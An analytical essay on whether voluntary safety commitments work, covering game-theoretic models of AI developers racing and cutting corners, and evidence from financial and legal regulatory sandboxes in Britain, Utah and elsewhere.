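
### Standing out from unsafe firms

Some companies volunteer because they want customers, employees or investors to know that they are safe. A promise can be evidence of this only if it burdens unsafe firms more than safe ones.

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $20 million to any AI developer. A careful developer already runs most of the necessary tests, so keeping a promise to run them all costs it $5 million. A careless one would have to spend $50 million. If both must do what they promise, only the careful developer signs, so customers can trust the signature. If nobody checks, the careless developer can sign and do nothing, so both sign and customers can't tell which one is careful.

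Third-party verification can restore the difference, but the penalty for cheating has to be large when detection is unlikely. If an auditor has a 10% chance of exposing a false promise, the careless developer will avoid making one only if exposure would cost it more than $200 million.

Even if signing a framework reliably signals that a developer is careful, this may be only a selection effect, in which developers that were already careful chose to sign. The framework changes behavior at firms that don't yet meet the standard but could do so for less than the reputation they would gain is worth. For example, a developer would spend $15 million to meet the standard if that earned it a reputation worth $20 million.

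Reputation can also give a firm a reason to keep an agreement after signing it. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, models a monopolist whose customers cannot judge the environmental quality of its product. The firm may supply low quality in a single round of sales, but when it expects repeated sales, it can gain by supplying high quality and building a reputation.

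This works only if customers eventually learn the truth, and in AI they may not. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that buyers will struggle to judge the safety of complex systems. Buyers could wait for failures to reveal which companies are careless, but some failures may be irreversible.

A promise doesn't signal that a firm is safe if unsafe firms sign it as readily as safe ones. Joining Responsible Care didn't signal that a firm was clean, because dirtier firms tended to join.

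### Keeping pace with rivals

A company that would prefer to be careful may still cut corners because it expects a rival to cut them. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, analysed this as a game between two companies. The table illustrates their framework with invented profits, in millions of dollars. Each cell gives company A's profit first, then company B's.

| | B develops safely | B cuts corners |
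|---|---|---|
| **A develops safely** | 60, 60 | 0, 80 |
| **A cuts corners** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

Both companies earn more if both are safe (top left) than if both cut corners (bottom right). But A earns more by cutting corners whatever B does: 80 instead of 60 if B is safe, and 40 instead of 0 if B is not. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and earn 40. Promising each other to be safe doesn't change these payoffs, so neither company has a financial reason to keep its word. A developer that promises to pause whatever its rivals do, as Anthropic did until February 2026, risks being the safe company that earns 0 while its rival cuts corners.

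Now suppose that an inspector detects half of all violations and fines the company $60 million for each one it detects. Cutting corners then costs an extra $30 million on average. If B is safe, A earns $50 million by cutting corners and $60 million by being safe. If B cuts corners, A earns $10 million by cutting corners and nothing by being safe. A now does best by matching B, and it will choose safety if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be safe.

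Raising the fine to $100 million makes the expected penalty $50 million. Safety is then A's better choice whatever B does, so A no longer needs to trust B. But if the inspector detects only one violation in twenty, the expected penalty falls to $5 million and both companies go back to cutting corners.

Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five things that make cooperation more likely. The others are a larger gain when everyone is safe, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that takes advantage of a careful rival, and a larger loss when everyone cuts corners. Fines and legal liability mainly change the last two. Drug companies also race to market, but they do not compete by neglecting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for them.

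The table is in some ways too pessimistic. Real companies face each other repeatedly, so one can retaliate if the other breaks its word, and many of their managers and employees care about more than profit. Being first may also be worth less than the table implies, since latecomers can copy the leader's research. But the table is too optimistic in assuming that companies can see exactly what their rivals did. Askell and colleagues accept that real companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is honouring an agreement. If developers kept up expensive safety work long after close rivals had abandoned it, with no penalty for stopping, competition would have to be weaker than this theory supposes.

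### Han's model of safety commitments

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, examined whether companies in such a race would make and keep safety commitments. In their model, two companies race through about 100 rounds of development for a prize much larger than anything they earn on the way. A safe company pays a cost each round. An unsafe company avoids that cost and, in the main examples, moves 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

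The best outcome depends on how likely that disaster is. At these speeds, the formulas give three ranges:

- If the risk is below about 33%, the companies are better off as a group when they take it.
- Between about 33% and 78%, they would do better if all were safe, but each is drawn towards cutting corners.
- Above about 78%, safety is in each company's own interest.

A regulator that punished all risk-taking would help in the middle range and do harm in the lowest, and it often would not know which range a new technology was in.

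Han and colleagues therefore let each company choose, before a race, whether to offer to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A company that commits and then cuts corners incurs a penalty, which in the main examples reduces its speed from 1.5 to 0.5. Either its rival imposes the penalty, which also slows the rival, or an outside institution does. A company that never commits can take risks without penalty.

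In the version with punishment by rivals, a population of 100 companies can follow five strategies:

- commit, keep the promise and punish rivals that break theirs;
- commit and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others;
- commit and cheat;
- refuse to commit and cut corners openly;
- refuse to commit but develop safely anyway.

Companies tend to copy the strategies that earn the most, and occasionally try another at random. The researchers calculated how much time the population of companies would spend on each strategy in the long run.

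When the risk was low, companies that openly cut corners dominated. At medium risk, companies that committed and punished cheats dominated, and at higher risk most companies developed safely without any commitment. At medium risk, commitments backed by penalties led to less unsafe development than penalties alone. Refusing to commit brought little advantage, because the punishing companies also cut corners against any rival that had not committed. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing, although weaker penalties were less effective at medium risk.

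Companies choose whether to make these commitments, but once one signs, its rival or the institution can see any violation and slow the company down. AI companies' pledges to governments, by contrast, carry no legal penalty. Han and colleagues found that cheats could survive when punishment slowed the punisher too much compared with the offender. The model therefore supports optional agreements with effective enforcement, but gives little reason to expect companies to keep unenforced promises.

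The finding that companies should sometimes take the risk is based only on the companies' own gains and losses. In the model, a careless company loses its profits in a disaster, and nobody else is hurt. If AI accidents also harm the public, society should accept a level of risk lower than 33%.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes this family of models more broadly. Most assume the winner takes everything, although several AI products may succeed side by side, and they leave out the social setting in which companies work.

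Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later tested how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played in pairs for at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people chose the unsafe option, and neither did players' general attitude to risk. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent did, and tended to choose it more when behind.

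This fits the theory that rivals' conduct matters, but the researchers had not planned those analyses, and their preregistered hypotheses failed. The players were also individuals in a short game, not companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, with language models as players, and finds that the models' strategies were more extreme than people's.

Fernández Domingos and Han did not let players make commitments, so their experiment tests the race in Han's model but not the remedy. Han and colleagues cite experiments on other group problems in which commitments made people cooperate more.

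## 2015 to 2024: who entered financial sandboxes and what they gained

A firm may gain by letting a regulator supervise it if investors and customers prefer firms they trust. Researchers have tried to measure that gain in Britain's sandbox for financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, announced the scheme in November 2015 and took its first applications in mid-2016. Most entrants were fintechs, companies that use new technology to provide services such as payments, loans or insurance. According to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, more than 95 other regulators have copied the idea.

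### From application to exit

A start-up called Laka wanted to sell bicycle insurance that customers would pay for at the end of each month, at a price based on that month's claims. Firms with such ideas have to meet five criteria, which an FCA guide sets out:

- The product is meant for the UK financial market.
- It is genuinely new, or a new use of an existing idea.
- Consumers stand to benefit and do not face undue risk.
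- The firm needs the sandbox, for example because the product does not fit easily within existing rules.
- The firm is ready to test, which generally means that it has already built a version of the product.

Applicants also submit a test plan. In a checklist, the FCA favours plans with clear objectives, limits and measures of success. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the current procedure. Officials screen each application in two to three weeks. A panel of senior staff then takes 8 to 12 weeks to decide, and applicants cannot appeal. A successful firm gets a case officer, who spends about four weeks helping it prepare the test.

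Firms in the sandbox still have to obey financial regulation. A company that wants to sell insurance needs the FCA's authorisation, even if it will have only a few dozen customers. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* lists the tools that officials can use to make a test easier.

| Tool | What it gives the firm | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorisation | Permission to carry out regulated business during the test | Covers only the agreed activities, often with a cap on the number or type of customers |
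| Informal steer | An early view of how the rules may apply | The firm relies on it at its own risk, and the FCA may change its mind |
| Individual guidance | The FCA's interpretation of its rules for that test | Applies to the specific test |
| Waiver or modification | Relief from an FCA rule that is too difficult to meet in a test | Cannot set aside national or international law |
| No-enforcement letter | A promise that the FCA will not take disciplinary action | Ends with the test and leaves the firm liable to its customers |

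Restricted authorisation was the most common tool in the sandbox's first year, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Firms cannot use the sandbox for some of the riskiest or most complex business, including taking deposits and underwriting insurance, so a start-up with a new kind of policy usually has to find an established insurer to carry the risk.

Officials agree extra safeguards with each firm. Laka capped its monthly premium so that customers knew the most they might pay. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free. The FCA made that firm hold extra capital in case it had to make many such loans at once. Companies that used digital currencies to send money abroad often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Every firm also needs an exit plan for stopping the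 test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

A test usually lasts about six months, and the firm sends the FCA a final report within three months of finishing. A firm with restricted authorisation can then apply to have the restrictions removed, as Laka did successfully. Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018) found that many firms seek full authorisation at this stage, while others use what they learned to revise their plans. About a third of the firms that tested in the first group significantly changed their business models before launching more widely.

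### How many firms took part

The FCA admitted firms in groups, called cohorts, until 2021 and has accepted applications year-round since then. The table uses figures the FCA (2026) released after a freedom-of-information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1 to 5 (2016 to 2019) | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Cohorts 6 and 7 (2020 and 2021) | 126 | 35 | 28% |
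| Calendar year 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The table leaves out the first months of year-round applications because the numbers conflict. The FCA's figures imply only two acceptances between the seventh cohort and the end of 2022, but Financial Planning Today's *600 firms use FCA's regulatory sandbox* reported 20 acceptances since August 2021. The difference may be partly because the FCA publishes a firm's name only once the firm starts testing.

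Participation varied widely even within the FCA's sandbox, from 31 firms in the second cohort to four in all of 2023. Low numbers did not always mean a lack of interest, since the FCA also turned applicants away. According to its performance page, *Theme 4*, most applicants refused in 2025/26 either did not need the support or did not have a genuinely new product.

Some accepted firms never ran a test. Of the 50 firms the FCA counted as accepted in the first two cohorts, nine could not go ahead, in some cases because they failed to secure a partner. Banks also refused accounts to several firms, especially those working with digital currencies. In fund tokenisation (recording shares in investment funds as digital tokens), only a quarter of accepted firms had tested their product by the end of 2023.

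By April 2019, 47 firms had completed a test and another 63 were testing or preparing to, according to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). The FCA had given 41 firms a restricted authorisation or changed an existing permission so that they could test. In 2017 the FCA reported that most firms with a restricted authorisation had since become fully authorised, but it gave no number.

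### More money from investors

The most detailed study of what these firms gained is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), which examined how much money firms raised between early 2014 and mid-2019. Three of the four economists who wrote it were at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

To reduce the selection effect, Cornelli and colleagues mainly compared early entrants with later ones, since the FCA had chosen both. The first cohort entered in November 2016 and the fifth in April 2019.

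Cornelli and colleagues had enough data on 56 firms from the first five cohorts. After entering, firms raised about 15% more than firms that had yet to enter, a gain of $700,000 per firm on an average of $4.7 million. The gain was largest in the first year and faded after about two. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half of the 6.1% average, so they describe firms as 50% more likely to raise capital.

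They then compared 54 of the entrants with 158 fintechs that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and a few other respects. The results were almost the same, with 15.1% more capital and a 3.3-point rise in the chance of raising any.

About 75% of entrants were still in business in early 2022, compared with 60% of the similar outsiders. Entrants' chance of receiving a patent in a given quarter also rose from 0.8% before entry by between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

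The evidence on survival is weaker than the evidence on funding, because it rests entirely on comparing entrants with firms outside the sandbox. The FCA generally expects applicants to have built a working version of their product, so entrants had already passed a stage at which many start-ups fail. The FCA itself compared entrants with rejected applicants and found that 76% of the first cohort were still active about two years later, against 57% of those it had rejected. All these firms had wanted to join, but officials had picked the ones that best met their criteria. The FCA accepts that it is very difficult to show that its support caused the better outcomes.

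Patents often take years to grant, so one that a firm received soon after entering a sandbox probably came from work it had done beforehand.

### Why investors might value admission

Cornelli and colleagues considered two explanations for the extra funding. The first is that admission brings FCA supervision, which gives investors some reassurance that a young company's product works and that regulators will allow it, both of which investors may struggle to judge. The second is that advice from a case officer makes it cheaper for the firm to comply with the rules.

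If the sandbox helps firms raise money by reducing investors' uncertainty, it should help most when investors know little about the firm. The funding gain was indeed larger for young firms, and most of it disappeared for firms above the median age. It was about twice as large for venture capital, which goes to early-stage companies, as for other investment. Foreign investors, who are likely to know less about a British start-up, increased their funding by 4.3% after a firm entered the sandbox, compared with 3.2% for domestic investors.

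The difference between foreign and domestic investors is the most persuasive of these results. Cornelli and colleagues compared investors in the same firm in the same quarter, which rules out any improvement in the firm that attracted both groups equally. A similar result for new investors is less informative. The study defined new investors as those that had put no money into the firm before the firm entered the sandbox, so their funding started at zero and could only rise.

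Cornelli and colleagues also found gains for small firms but not for firms linked to large listed companies. However, they attribute this difference to two of the large firms, which had raised a great deal of money before entering the sandbox.

The evidence for lower regulatory costs is more indirect. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law gained about half as much as others, presumably because they needed a case officer's advice less. That difference was only marginally significant, but it matches what firms said in interviews. According to FF News's report on Deloitte's research, most firms found authorisation daunting, and start-ups with no experience of financial regulation struggled most.

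The FCA says that it authorises firms with support from its innovation services about 40% faster than usual. For sandbox firms, however, it counts the time only from when they apply for authorisation, after weeks of help from officials. Including those weeks, the sandbox may speed up the process by less than 40%.

### Whether firms entered when they were about to grow

When a firm entered the sandbox may have depended on its prospects, because the FCA admits only firms that are ready to test. Its guide says firms will generally have signed contracts with partners, recruited a core team and raised the money for the test before they apply. A company that has done all this is close to launching its product and would probably be looking for investors anyway.

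Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They also note that a firm might delay fundraising until the FCA had accepted it into the sandbox, hoping to raise more. Some of the increase after entry would then be money the firm could have raised earlier.

They found that fundraising was not already growing faster among firms about to enter, and that the cohorts were broadly alike in age and other respects. These checks are reassuring but not conclusive. A firm that timed its entry to coincide with its launch could show no increase in fundraising beforehand and a sharp one afterwards. With only 56 firms, quite large differences between cohorts can also go undetected. For example, firms in the third cohort were about 30 percentage points more likely to have revenue than those in the first, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from chance.

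The 15% figure is also less precise than it looks. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters studied, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added 1 to each amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, a change in this measure depends on the unit used and cannot be read as a simple percentage. If a firm raises nothing in one quarter and $1 million in the next, the measure rises by 13.8 when amounts are in dollars but by only 0.69 when they are in millions. The researchers also found a positive effect with methods designed for data with many zeros, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

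Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a less favourable conclusion. They matched 38 entrants with 38 fast-growing start-ups founded in the same industry and year. Entrants were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter, but this was true before they entered as well as after. Entry itself lowered the chance by an estimated 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Results were similar when they compared entrants only with one another, as Cornelli and colleagues had done. They concluded that the sandbox mainly selected better companies.

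This does not refute the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. The margin of error around the estimate of minus 1.4 includes that rise, since it runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. The samples also differed. Hellmann and his co-authors excluded firms more than seven years old at entry, and the entrants in their data raised money in 17% of quarters rather than 6%.

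Hellmann and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement may come from the statistical models. Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of entry to vary with a firm's age, its location and the gender of its chief executive. In such a model, the headline figure can describe one type of firm rather than the average firm.

A stronger test would compare applicants that narrowly met the FCA's criteria with those that narrowly missed them. Outside researchers cannot run this test because the FCA does not publish the names of firms it rejects. Britain's sandbox had more participants than any other when Hellmann and colleagues wrote, so there was no larger scheme to study instead.

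Cornelli and colleagues cite evidence that fintech funding rises in countries that open a sandbox, but governments may open sandboxes because the industry is already growing.

Firms outside the sandbox may have benefited too. Hellmann and colleagues found that, after a company entered, more fast-growing start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. One possible reason is that competitors can copy a solution once the FCA has accepted it. Hellmann and colleagues give the example of a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA to let investors prove their knowledge through online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect approval for the same approach.

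If such benefits are real, comparing entrants with other firms in their industry would understate what the sandbox achieved. But the finding comes from at most 23 industries, and the effect was clear in only some of the quarters tested. Sandbox applicants may also have been drawn to industries that were about to expand.

### What funding says about conduct

A company can attract investment and survive with a product that harms its customers. The FCA also doesn't judge a firm's value as an investment when it admits the firm to the sandbox. It says it does not focus on whether an applicant's business is likely to be viable or profitable, and it tells firms to avoid applications "seeking endorsement".

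Firms and investors nevertheless seem to treat admission as a signal. Some participants told Deloitte it was a "badge of honour" that made them more credible to investors and customers. The FCA now advertises the findings that sandbox firms are 50% more likely to raise funding and raise 15% more. The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* warns that such schemes could make it unclear which products are reliable and which depend on government support. An investor may reasonably infer from admission that a firm will probably get its licence, but the funding studies don't give customers enough evidence to infer that its product is safe.

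A few tests measured what happened to customers. In the first cohort, the bank HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app with automated rules for saving. Customers who used the rules saved about 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. This is evidence that one product worked as intended during a short test. Most tests of new financial products lack a comparison group like this one.

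There is also some evidence that the sandbox changed how firms behaved. Entry was voluntary, but unlike a pledge, the sandbox placed legally binding limits on a firm's authorisation. The FCA reported in 2017 that every test had followed its standard safeguards. One firm told officials that regular contact with them had led it to develop more rigorous policies than it otherwise would have. This is a direct claim that the sandbox made a difference, but it comes from one firm with an interest in pleasing its regulator. Neither of the two funding studies examined whether firms kept their extra safeguards after the FCA lifted the restrictions.

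## 2016 to 2025: learning, customer harm and regulatory capture in sandboxes

Extra funding benefits the firms in a sandbox. The public is supposed to benefit because officials learn how new products work before writing rules for them, and because customers get some protection while a product is untried. Critics fear that sandboxes lead to regulatory capture instead. The evidence comes mainly from finance and from a legal services sandbox in Utah. In *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes*, a World Bank study, Appaya, Gradstein and Haji (2022) counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries.

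### Lessons that changed a rule and lessons that did not

The FCA's review of its sandbox's first year contains observations that officials could hardly have made without the sandbox tests. Seventeen firms in the first two cohorts used distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind digital currencies. One of them converted pounds into South African rand through a digital currency in under an hour, and its best rates were 5 to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. Officials also saw what held such services back, including volatile currency values, transaction fees and uncertainty about how long a transfer would take. The FCA wrote that it would use these findings in policymaking and supervision, but it did not name any rule it had changed because of them.

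Lauren Fahy's research on the same sandbox deals with an earlier step, getting firms to cooperate with a regulator at all. In *Fostering regulator-innovator collaboration at the frontline*, she notes that innovative businesses are often small, inexperienced and mistrustful of officials. Her case study shows how contact with frontline staff can win them over, in ways that differ from what works in mature industries. In *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation*, she used documents, a questionnaire and interviews to examine how the FCA's reputation affected firms' willingness to take part. Both studies help explain how a regulator gets information, which is a separate question from whether it acts on it.

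Other regulators can point to a rule or standard that followed a test.

| Regulator | What firms tested | What the regulator did next |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's central bank | Checking new customers' identity online | Published draft rules for online checks |
| Thailand's central bank | Payment by standardised QR code | Agreed common standards with the industry |
| Kenya's Capital Markets Authority | A website where investors lend to small businesses | Updated its guidelines on this kind of lending |
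| Colombia's financial regulator | Various products | Issued rules on cloud computing, cybersecurity and payments |
| Britain's FCA, in its first year | 41 products, many of them using digital currencies or automated advice | Reported lessons for policy, without naming a changed rule |

The Malaysian case is one of the clearest. Two fintechs and seven banks tested online identity checks in a special track of the sandbox. One participant, the money-transfer company MoneyMatch, verified customers through video calls and facial recognition. It finished its test in June 2019, and the central bank published its draft rules that December. But the central bank had chosen online identity checks as the track's theme, so it was presumably considering a change before any firm began testing. CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows*, from a partnership that promotes access to finance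 in poor countries, similarly notes that such tests may inform a new rule without being the reason the regulator decided to write one.

Colombia's procedure links sandbox tests to rule changes. A firm that completes the sandbox gets a two-year licence, during which the regulator decides whether to change the rules permanently for everyone. Officials therefore can't ignore a test result without deciding to.

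It is less certain how common such changes are. Appaya and colleagues write that about 50% of regulators reported a change in regulation after live testing. On a closely related question in CGAP and World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), which supplied much of their data, 11 of 24 regulators reported changing a rule because of a sandbox or similar scheme. Only 31 of the 62 regulators surveyed replied, and those with a success to report may have been more likely to reply.

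Far more regulators reported learning from sandboxes than acting on what they learned. About 85% told World Bank researchers that a sandbox had helped them judge whether their rules were suitable, and 73% that it had improved their understanding of fintech. Some of the gap is harmless, since a test can show that a rule doesn't need to change. In other cases the regulator lacks the power to change the rule. Morocco's central bank considered a sandbox but dropped the idea, partly because most of the firms that approached it already fitted the existing rules. The others needed a new banking law, which parliament would still have had to pass after a successful test.

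Even where a rule did change, the sandbox may not have caused the change. Some policymakers told Appaya and colleagues that open conversation with firms was the useful part, and the surveyed regulators held most of their conversations with firms outside a sandbox.

### The cost of each firm helped

Firms can have those conversations more cheaply through an advice service, often called an innovation office or hub, which answers questions from any firm that asks. In one survey that Appaya and colleagues cite, such offices had helped 2,163 firms and sandboxes had helped 180. The survey by CGAP and the World Bank found a smaller gap, with hubs accepting 1,390 firms and sandboxes accepting 200.

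Nobody has published a reliable cost per firm for either kind of scheme. CGAP reports that regulators estimated the cost of their schemes at $25,000 to more than $1 million, with 1 to 25 staff. The costs may vary partly because only some regulators counted salaries. The first survey still allows a rough comparison. Advice offices helped 12 times as many firms as sandboxes did, so they spent less per firm unless their total spending was at least 12 times as high. In a hypothetical case, a regulator that spends $500,000 on a sandbox for ten firms pays $50,000 per firm, while an advice office that helps 120 firms with the same budget pays about $4,200.

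The comparison favours the advice offices because it counts a firm that received one answer the same as a firm that had a case officer for six months. A better measure would be how many firms need the longer support. In Singapore, three-quarters of the applicants to the central bank's sandbox either withdrew or turned out to be able to proceed without it. Germany's financial regulators have no sandbox. They hold open consultation meetings with start-ups, which have led them to adjust how they apply some rules, such as those on the qualifications of company directors.

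A live test is worthwhile when officials need evidence they can't get from a conversation, such as whether facial recognition reliably identifies bank customers. They don't need a live test to decide whether a company needs a licence.

### Complaints in Utah's legal sandbox

Customers' experience is harder to document than regulators' learning. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* reports that almost 70% of 23 regulators with a financial sandbox had safeguards for the customers of firms being tested, so about seven had none. Yet Appaya and colleagues found no recorded complaint against a sandbox firm in any country. With dozens of schemes in operation, this probably reflects poor record-keeping more than an absence of problems. Appaya and colleagues suggest that regulators survey customers after each test.

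Utah kept better records. In August 2020 the state's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services, which it plans to run until 2027. American states generally allow only lawyers to give legal advice and to own law firms. In the sandbox, companies owned by other people can sell legal services, and staff or software can do some work that the law otherwise reserves for lawyers. The companies regularly report how many services they have delivered, and dissatisfied clients can complain to the office that runs the scheme. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three harms that the office regulates:

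- The client got an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result.
- The client failed to exercise a legal right through ignorance or bad advice.
- The client bought an unnecessary or inappropriate service.

Clients made very few complaints. By January 2024 the companies had delivered 76,216 services and received 14 complaints, nine of them about one of the three harms. That is one complaint per 5,444 services, and one harm-related complaint per 8,468. These figures come from the most detailed study of the scheme, *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025). The evaluation also repeats the office's figure of one complaint per 4,011 services, which would mean 19 complaints, and puts the rate below 0.01%, although 14 complaints work out at about 0.018%.

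Earlier figures are also inconsistent. LawSites' *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) gives one complaint per 2,123 services, from data for June 2022. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022) gives less than one per 4,800 for the period up to that September. A running total of complaints cannot fall, and the number of services did not double in three months, so the June figure probably covers all complaints and the September figure only those about a regulated harm.

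Few complaints need not mean little harm, because clients can complain only about problems they notice, and someone who lost a legal right through ignorance may never find out. End-of-life planning, which includes wills, was the largest category of work for most of the first 18 months, and a badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the client has died. Clients who do notice a problem have little to gain by complaining, since the bar states on the form that the office does not help to resolve complaints. Nobody knows what proportion of harmed clients complain, but if it were one in 100, nine complaints would imply 900 cases of harm, or one for every 85 services.

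The court accepted part of this criticism. In March 2023 it required companies to send surveys to their clients, in response to objections that waiting for complaints was too passive. It also acknowledged that it had very little data on whether clients were benefiting.

Audits are a more active check, and the office carried out three. In each, it found that the services were at least satisfactory and that clients had suffered no material or substantial harm. Eisenberg, a trial lawyer critical of the scheme, objected in 2022 that the office had not disclosed how the audits worked. The office had completed three audits by August 2022, and the evaluation, whose figures run to January 2024, still reports only three, although the number of services had almost tripled in the meantime.

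The complaint rate is also weak evidence about the new kinds of provider that the sandbox was meant to test, because lawyers delivered 79% of the services. Nonlawyers and software, with a lawyer involved, delivered 13,932. If all nine harm-related complaints concerned those services, the rate would be one in about 1,550, more than five times the overall figure but still low. The sandbox produced no data on the most experimental models. The court authorised one company that it classed as highly innovative, and that company withdrew without serving a client. LawSites' *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) reports that, as of 2025, no company in the sandbox was using software to deliver services without a lawyer's oversight.

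Ordinary lawyers would be the natural comparison. The research that LawSites described in 2022 found that sandbox companies did not attract substantially more complaints than lawyers. But Cornett and colleagues write that nobody systematically collects equivalent data on traditional legal services, so that finding is weak evidence.

Under the court's founding order, officials should instead judge risk against the legal help that people could otherwise get, which for many Utahns is very little. Seventeen of the state's 29 counties have fewer than one lawyer per 1,000 residents, and companies in the sandbox had served clients in 15 of those 17 by September 2022. A service that makes occasional errors might leave these clients better off than no service. To find out, the office would have to track outcomes for both clients and similar people who got no help, which neither complaints nor audits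 do.

Cornett and colleagues work for IAALS, the research institute whose model Utah largely used for its sandbox, so they have some stake in its success. But they describe the data on quality as extremely limited, and they report that early in 2025 the office removed its archive of monthly reports from its website without giving a reason. The office later resumed monthly publication with fewer figures.

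### Upstart's no-action letter

A regulator can also require a company to supply data on its decisions instead of waiting for customers to complain. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did this with Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Upstart's model considers education and employment history as well as the usual credit records. This may help people with a short credit history, but education and employment can also be proxies for race or family wealth, and US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race.

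In 2017 the bureau gave Upstart a no-action letter, which is a regulator's assurance that it does not intend to take enforcement action over a particular practice. The letter covered Upstart's use of the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart had to report on its lending and on how its decisions compared with those of a conventional model.

The bureau published results in August 2019. On the same applications, Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers than the conventional model, at interest rates that were 16% lower on average. For example, if the conventional model approved 100 people at an average rate of 20%, Upstart's would approve 127 at 16.8%.

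These are large benefits for borrowers, if the comparison was fair. But Upstart supplied the simulations, and averages cannot show whether the model treated similar applicants from different groups alike. Appaya and colleagues concluded that the tests had eased the bureau's concern about bias and shown that Upstart complied with lending law. The second conclusion goes too far, because a no-action letter is a statement about enforcement, not a ruling that a company obeys the law.

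The bureau renewed the letter in 2020. In 2022 Upstart told the bureau it wanted to add many new variables to its model, which the bureau needed time to review. Upstart asked to be released from the letter so that it could add them without waiting, and the bureau ended it that June. The special reporting ended too, just as the model was about to change. Upstart remained subject to lending law, but the extra supervision lasted only while the company wanted to keep the letter.

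### Capture, privilege and "riskwashing"

Hilary Allen, an American law professor and prominent critic of sandboxes, argues that a regulator's duty to protect customers and the financial system from risky products conflicts with the job sandboxes give it of helping the firms that make them. Regulators in different places may also compete to attract those firms, most easily by lowering their requirements.

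Some supporters of sandboxes share part of this worry. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) describes an undeniable tension between promoting innovation and limiting risk. Germany's financial regulators decided against a sandbox partly because promoting competition is not a main part of their legal mandate, and partly because they feared that sponsoring particular firms would create conflicts of interest. The survey by CGAP and the World Bank found that regulators' reasons for opening sandboxes and similar schemes did not always match their mandates. This evidence shows that the conflict is real, but not that any regulator has given way to it.

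Critics in political economy use the term "riskwashing" for a different danger. They argue that sandboxes mainly promote fintech, because supervised testing makes a risky product look safe. The product then spreads more easily, including into parts of life that previously had little to do with finance. This can happen without any official acting improperly. For example, a lending app could pass a six-month test with a few hundred customers and still push many people into debt once millions use it.

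The charge holds only if people read more into a test than it can support, and some do. The World Bank's account of Upstart treats a no-action letter as proof of legal compliance. Some leaders of Utah's sandbox were concerned that companies were using their authorisation as a kind of endorsement by the court, and IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* lists this concern among the possible limits on the scheme's wider effect. But evidence is lacking that customers bought harmful products because of such an impression.

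The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox*, by Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell, warns that sandboxes can put competitors at a disadvantage, because a company in a sandbox gets help that a rival with an equally good product does not. Appaya and colleagues describe two cases that show how this can happen. PrivyID, an Indonesian company, tested electronic signatures for credit card applications, and many banks wanted to work with it once it was in the sandbox. In Rwanda, a payments company called Riha was the only firm in the central bank's sandbox and had been there for almost two years. Its managers said they could not have operated without the sandbox.

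Privilege of this kind is not necessarily capture. If PrivyID's rivals lost business but customers got their cards in 15 minutes instead of several days, the public may have gained overall. Regulators can also design sandboxes to avoid much of the privilege. Australia let any eligible fintech, not just those chosen by officials, test certain products for up to 12 months without a licence if it had fewer than 100 retail customers and kept its total exposure below A$5 million. Australia later gave its regulator more say over who could use the exemption, which protects customers better but brings back some of the discretion that worried Knight and Mitchell.

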